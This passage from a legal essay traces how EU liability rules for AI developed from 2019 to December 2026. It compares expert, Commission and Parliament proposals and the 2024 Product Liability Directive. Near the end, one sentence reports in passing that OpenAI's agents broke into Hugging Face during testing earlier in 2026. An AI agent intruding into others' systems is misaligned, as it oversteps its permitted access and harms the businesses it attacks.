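The Commission raised strict liability only for AI with a "specific risk profile", meaning autonomous applications that may seriously harm interests such as life, health and property and that expose the public at large to risks. This description is closer to the two conditions in Eurosmart's account than to the wording of finding 9. The Commission's examples were mainly machines that move in public spaces, such as fully autonomous vehicles, drones and delivery robots, but it also included services with similar risks, such as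 managing traffic or power distribution. These services go beyond the moving machines that the experts had in mind.

For these applications, the Commission asked whether and how far victims needed the kind of strict liability that national laws already imposed for cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. It also asked whether to combine strict liability with a duty to take out "available" insurance. The word "available" matters because insurers might refuse to offer such cover, as the experts had warned.

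All other applications, which the Commission expected to be the large majority, would stay under fault liability. For these, the Commission was "reflecting" on whether to adapt the burden of proof for causation and fault. The experts had proposed a presumption against defendants who had kept no log or refused to share it, but the Commission described this situation as an issue that the experts had "flagged".

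| Issue | Expert group, November 2019 | Account of the January 2020 presentation | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | The operator with more control over the risk, and the producer for defects | The manufacturer or operator, with no choice between them | The producer for defects, as before; otherwise left open |
| For which AI | Technology used outside private settings that may typically cause significant harm | Fully autonomous AI that exposes the public at large and threatens an interest of high value | AI with a "specific risk profile", mainly machines in public spaces and services with similar risks |
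| Who proves what | The victim generally proves causation, with presumptions and reversals in defined cases | The victim proves the claim, but an operator who broke cybersecurity rules must disprove fault | The victim, as before; the Commission asks whether to ease or reverse the burden for fault and causation |
| Insurance | Compulsory where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay | Compulsory for high-risk AI | The Commission asks whether to make available insurance compulsory alongside strict liability |

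The Commission retreated furthest from the experts' position on who should be liable. The experts had chosen the operator, whereas the Commission wrote that the choice of liable person could affect the development and uptake of AI and would need careful assessment. It did not mention frontend and backend operators, or the experts' proposals on robots as helpers and on joint liability for suppliers who market their products as a unit.

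It was reasonable for the Commission to ask these questions, because it had only just opened a consultation and some of the experts' proposals would have had far-reaching effects on national law. But respondents who read only the Commission's text would not have learned that its advisers had already answered several of them. The Commission also gave no threshold for a specific risk profile, so it did not resolve the vagueness that Bertolini and Episcopo criticised in the experts' distinction between high and low risk.

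### The White Paper and its consultation

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarised the liability analysis in a box, repeated the principle of equal protection and added that innovation should be able to continue. Its main subject was a possible new law with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

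"High-risk" had another meaning here. An application would generally qualify if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use was likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment system would normally fail the second condition. AI used in recruitment or for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would always be high-risk.

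A surgical robot would therefore probably be high-risk under the White Paper, although Eurosmart's account of January had placed surgical devices in the low-risk group. Both classifications can be right, because "high risk" served a different purpose in each. The White Paper was about preventing harm, and a dangerous machine needs good training data and supervision even if it endangers only one patient at a time. The January test was about who should pay for harm even when they were not at fault.

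The White Paper's duty to keep records concerned how developers had programmed and trained a system, and the records were to be available in particular to the authorities. An accident victim usually needs a log of what the machine did and a right to see it, so the duty would not have replaced the experts' logging rule either.

According to the European Commission, the public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and included safety and liability as one of its three topics. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, reports more than 1,250 contributions worldwide. In the online questionnaire, 60.7 per cent of respondents favoured revising the Product Liability Directive to cover the risks of certain AI applications, and 47 per cent wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications.

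The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. The two results are also hard to compare, because one concerns certain AI applications and the other concerns all of them. Some of those who rejected a change for all AI might have accepted one for drones or delivery robots. The figures also do not show how many respondents wanted strict liability or compulsory insurance. The Commission therefore had a reasonably clear majority for reopening the 1985 directive but much less guidance on the other questions.

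### Officials and the adopted text

DG JUST's contract law unit also consulted stakeholders directly. The European Commission's *Webinars on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the unit as the contact for three online sessions on civil liability on 8 June, each limited to twenty participants from industry, consumer and victims' organisations, universities, law firms and the general public. The announcement excluded the Product Liability Directive from the discussion. This fits the division of labour in the expert group, where DG JUST did not help manage the formation on the directive.

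Staudenmayer's unit was thus closely involved in the questions about fault, strict liability and insurance. His influence on the Commission's text is much less certain. The risk test and the link between cybersecurity rules and the burden of proof appear in both Eurosmart's January account and the 2020 report. He may have been describing ideas that his unit was already drafting. But both texts draw on the experts' report, which could explain the resemblance even if he contributed nothing.

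The 2018 essay gives a further reason for caution. In it, Staudenmayer and his co-authors argued for strict liability for the operators of machines that endanger others. If his published views had determined the result, the Commission would probably have at least preferred to hold the operator liable rather than the producer. It left the choice open in a report that it adopted as an institution and that names no individual drafter.

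## What EU legislation kept and dropped, 2020–2026

The European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, called for the operator to be liable for dangerous AI. Eight months earlier, the Commission had left open who should be liable. The resolution's annex contains a draft regulation, which Parliament asked the Commission to propose.

### Parliament's draft regulation

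Parliament kept the experts' distinction between frontend and backend operators but made them jointly liable. The expert group had wanted only the operator with more control to be strictly liable. Under Parliament's draft, a pedestrian hurt by a listed delivery robot could claim the full sum from the retailer that sent it out. The retailer would then recover a share from the firm running the software, based on how much control each had. If that firm was already liable as a producer, the Product Liability Directive would normally apply to it instead.

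Strict liability would have covered AI systems on a list, which the Commission would review at least every six months. This largely addressed Bertolini and Episcopo's complaint that operators would learn which rules applied to them only after an accident. To be listed, a system needed a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Parliament contrasted people on a public square, who cannot know that they are about to encounter such a system, with surgical patients, who have usually agreed to its use. Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm.

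For all other AI, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault. He could have avoided liability by proving that he had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. If a hacker had caused the damage and was untraceable or had no money, the operator would have had to pay anyway, much as under strict liability.

Operators of listed systems would have needed insurance. For each accident, they would have paid at most €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If a heavy drone fell into a crowd and badly injured ten people, those ten would have had to share €2 million. Parliament encouraged member states to set up special funds for such cases. Even so, the cap fits poorly with Parliament's own principle that people deserve the same protection whether or not AI caused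 their harm.

Parliament no longer pursued the "electronic persons" of its 2017 resolution, and now considered legal personality for AI unnecessary.

### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with two proposals. One would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would help victims who had to prove fault under national law.

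For the AI Liability Directive, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared three options:

- easier proof alone;
- easier proof combined with strict liability for AI with a "specific risk profile", possibly with compulsory insurance;
- easier proof now, and a later review of whether strict liability was needed.

The Commission chose the staged approach, with the later review.

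The Commission's version of strict liability stayed close to the risk test in its 2020 report, though a danger to unwitting third parties might have been enough even if the public at large was not in danger. Like the experts, the Commission would have made the operator liable. It included only professional operators, because consumers have little influence over how a highly autonomous system behaves.

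The Commission waited mainly because it lacked evidence. Most of the relevant products were not yet on the market, no court had decided a case about them, and insurers had little accident data for calculating premiums. The Commission also could not tell whether victims would still go uncompensated once proof became easier. It acknowledged that if they did, this gap in compensation would persist until the review was over.

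Business opposition also mattered. In the consultation, 59 of 84 business respondents opposed EU strict liability rules that let member states go further, while 68 of 88 citizen respondents favoured fully harmonised strict liability.

The Commission's staff scored each option on six criteria. Immediate strict liability received 21 points, losing one each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. The other two options, including the staged approach, each received 24. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) ranks the staged approach highest without mentioning the tie. The choice between the two was political, since the staged approach's review clause went some way towards what Parliament and most non-business respondents had asked for.

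The economic evidence for the Commission's choice was also indirect. The Commission estimated that making proof easier would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, but the underlying study had examined easier proof only in combination with strict liability. The Commission considered the results still largely relevant because most of the expected gain came from legal certainty and more uniform rules.

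### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission illustrated its proposal with an autonomous cleaning robot that injures someone. Suppose the victim sues the company operating the robot, and the robot counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI safety requirements.

If she could show that her claim was plausible, a court could order the company or the robot's provider to disclose relevant evidence that the AI Act required them to keep. The instructions for use, for example, might show that the robot was unsafe on uneven ground. If the company was the defendant and refused to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

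The victim might then prove that the company had used the robot on uneven ground anyway. Ordinarily, she would also have to show how this mistake made the robot behave as it did, which may be impossible with an opaque system. Under the proposal, the court would presume this link if it was likely in the circumstances. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that somebody had pushed the robot. The victim would still have to prove that the robot's behaviour caused her injury.

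For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure rule did not apply. For high-risk AI, a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. People using AI privately were mostly exempt. The presumption was also not meant for AI that only advises a human, such as a system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

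A victim who could not prove carelessness would usually have gained little. The experts had wanted to reverse the burden of proof where proving fault was disproportionately difficult and costly. The European Commission rejected a reversal partly because 54 of 86 business respondents opposed it and partly because it would leave victims of AI better off than other victims. The second reason is persuasive against Parliament's presumption of fault for all unlisted AI, but weaker against the experts' narrower rule, which was meant to compensate for a difficulty that other victims do not face.

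### What the new Product Liability Directive changed

The other proposal became law in 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It makes clear that a programmer's mistake can lead to product liability, because "product" now includes software. The exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service also counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. For instance, a manufacturer that builds an outside traffic-data service into a car may be liable when faulty data make the car unsafe.

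The rules on later defects follow the experts closely. Manufacturers keep the later defect defence, but not for defects caused by software, updates or the lack of a necessary safety update, if these are within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a manufacturer that could have fixed a security weakness remotely can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale.

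The legislation kept the development risk defence, although the experts had wanted to abolish it. The defence now applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale or at any later time while the manufacturer still controlled the product. This makes it harder to use for a car that the manufacturer regularly updates. If a self-learning system develops a fault that nobody could have discovered during that time, the victim may still go without compensation. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may add new exclusions for specific kinds of products if the public interest justifies them.

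Victims still bear the burden of proof, but several rebuttable presumptions help them. A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

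Article 10(4) requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. In one respect this goes further than the experts' proposal on defects, which required the victim to prove first that the technology had caused the harm. Courts may also require a party to present its evidence in an understandable form where the cost is proportionate. That partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that a victim who receives a log would need an engineer to read it.

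A claimant gets less help if no log exists, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot without a recorder cannot rely on the presumption that applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. She would have to show that a defect was at least likely.

| Issue | Expert group, 2019 | EU law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous machines in public spaces | Strict liability of the operator with more control | No general EU rule; national law decides |
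| Insurance | Compulsory for some high-risk technology | No new duty for AI; existing duties for motor vehicles and heavier drones continue |
| Software and later defects | Producer liable while it controls updates | Largely the same |
| Development risk defence | Should not apply | Still available, but covers the whole period of the manufacturer's control |
| Proof against producers | Reversal if a defect is too difficult or costly to prove | Disclosure and rebuttable presumptions, including for causation |
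| Proof of fault against others | Presumptions, and reversal in difficult cases | National law; the Commission withdrew its proposal |
| Missing logs | Presumption about what the data would have shown | Presumption only if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it has |

The new directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Member states can no longer cap a producer's liability. Victims whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to sue instead of ten.

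### Producer or operator

The 2024 directive made producers the main target of EU liability law for AI. Whether this is the right choice remains in dispute.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, favours concentrating liability on producers. The argument is strongest for machines that leave their users little to decide, such as self-driving cars. Wagner's *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) points out that manufacturers and users are already subject to liability rules, most of which apply to any technology, from horse-drawn coaches to ships. On this view, advocates of a special rule for operators have to show what existing rules fail to cover.

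One answer is that product liability, even in its new form, requires a defect. A delivery robot may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect and still run somebody over. The producer then owes nothing, and a careful retailer may owe nothing either. Strict operator liability would cover this accident and give the retailer a reason to consider how many robots to send out, and when and where, which the producer often cannot control. A supporter of producer liability could reply that legislators might drop the defect requirement. That would cover the victim too, but the retailer's decisions would affect its own costs only through the price or terms that the producer sets.

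The two positions differ mainly over businesses that use somebody else's machine. They are closer when the producer also operates the machines, as with a fleet of autonomous taxis. They also overlap for backend operators, because a firm that keeps supplying a product's software may now be liable as a manufacturer.

Christiane Wendehorst had sat in the expert group that chose the operator as the party to hold liable. She addressed the question in a chapter called "Product Liability or Operator Liability for AI". The chapter appeared in a volume that followed another Münster colloquium, held in November 2022, two months after the Commission's proposals. Other contributors wrote about operator liability, recourse and insurance. Frederico Oliveira da Silva called the AI liability proposal "an obstacle course for consumers".

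The volume opens with *Liability for AI*, a 2023 essay by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, who also wrote their 2019 introduction together. The essay's subtitle refers to "a new chapter" in adapting European private law to the digital transition. By the time talks on the AI Liability Directive resumed in July 2024, after a long wait for the AI Act, Staudenmayer had been running a different unit for more than a year.

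Scholars who want strict liability also disagree about where it should apply. Hacker (2022) bases the choice on whether society should accept the harm. He would reserve strict liability for high-risk AI that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Systems that unavoidably harm some people, such as credit scoring that rejects applicants, would face only rebuttable presumptions. The experts and Parliament, who looked largely at whether the victim had any say in the risk, had doubts about strict liability for medical AI where a patient has agreed to treatment.

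Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI with a single responsible operator. This continues the argument he and Episcopo made earlier that every victim needs one obvious defendant. When the study came out in July 2025, the Commission had already announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive.

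### The withdrawal and the position in December 2026

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. It foresaw no agreement on the proposal and said it would consider whether to make another or take a different approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

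Negotiations had barely begun, so it is hard to judge whether agreement was really out of reach. According to the European Parliament's overview of the file, *AI liability directive*, national governments had held only preliminary discussions. Poland, which was chairing them in early 2025, wanted to continue. So did Axel Voss, the MEP responsible for the proposal, who planned to publish his draft report that June. But in May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

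Parliament was still divided a year later, when it debated the issue on 22 October 2026. The Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended its decision.

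Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, but the Commission argued in 2022 that accidents would still happen and victims would need liability rules. A better argument against reviving the proposal is that the new product liability rules might be enough, and nobody has yet had a chance to see how they work.

Those rules may not cover harm caused by accidents during AI testing, several of which have happened recently. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes how incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm caused before a system goes on sale. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A company harmed in this way has no claim under the 2024 directive, which compensates only natural persons. An individual's claim might also fail,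 because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service. The withdrawn proposal would have allowed businesses to claim, but they would still have had to prove fault.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Austria looked likely to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria passes its law, its courts can interpret existing law in light of the directive but cannot apply the new rules directly against a manufacturer.

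The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, and because victims generally have ten years to sue, courts could still receive claims under it in 2036.
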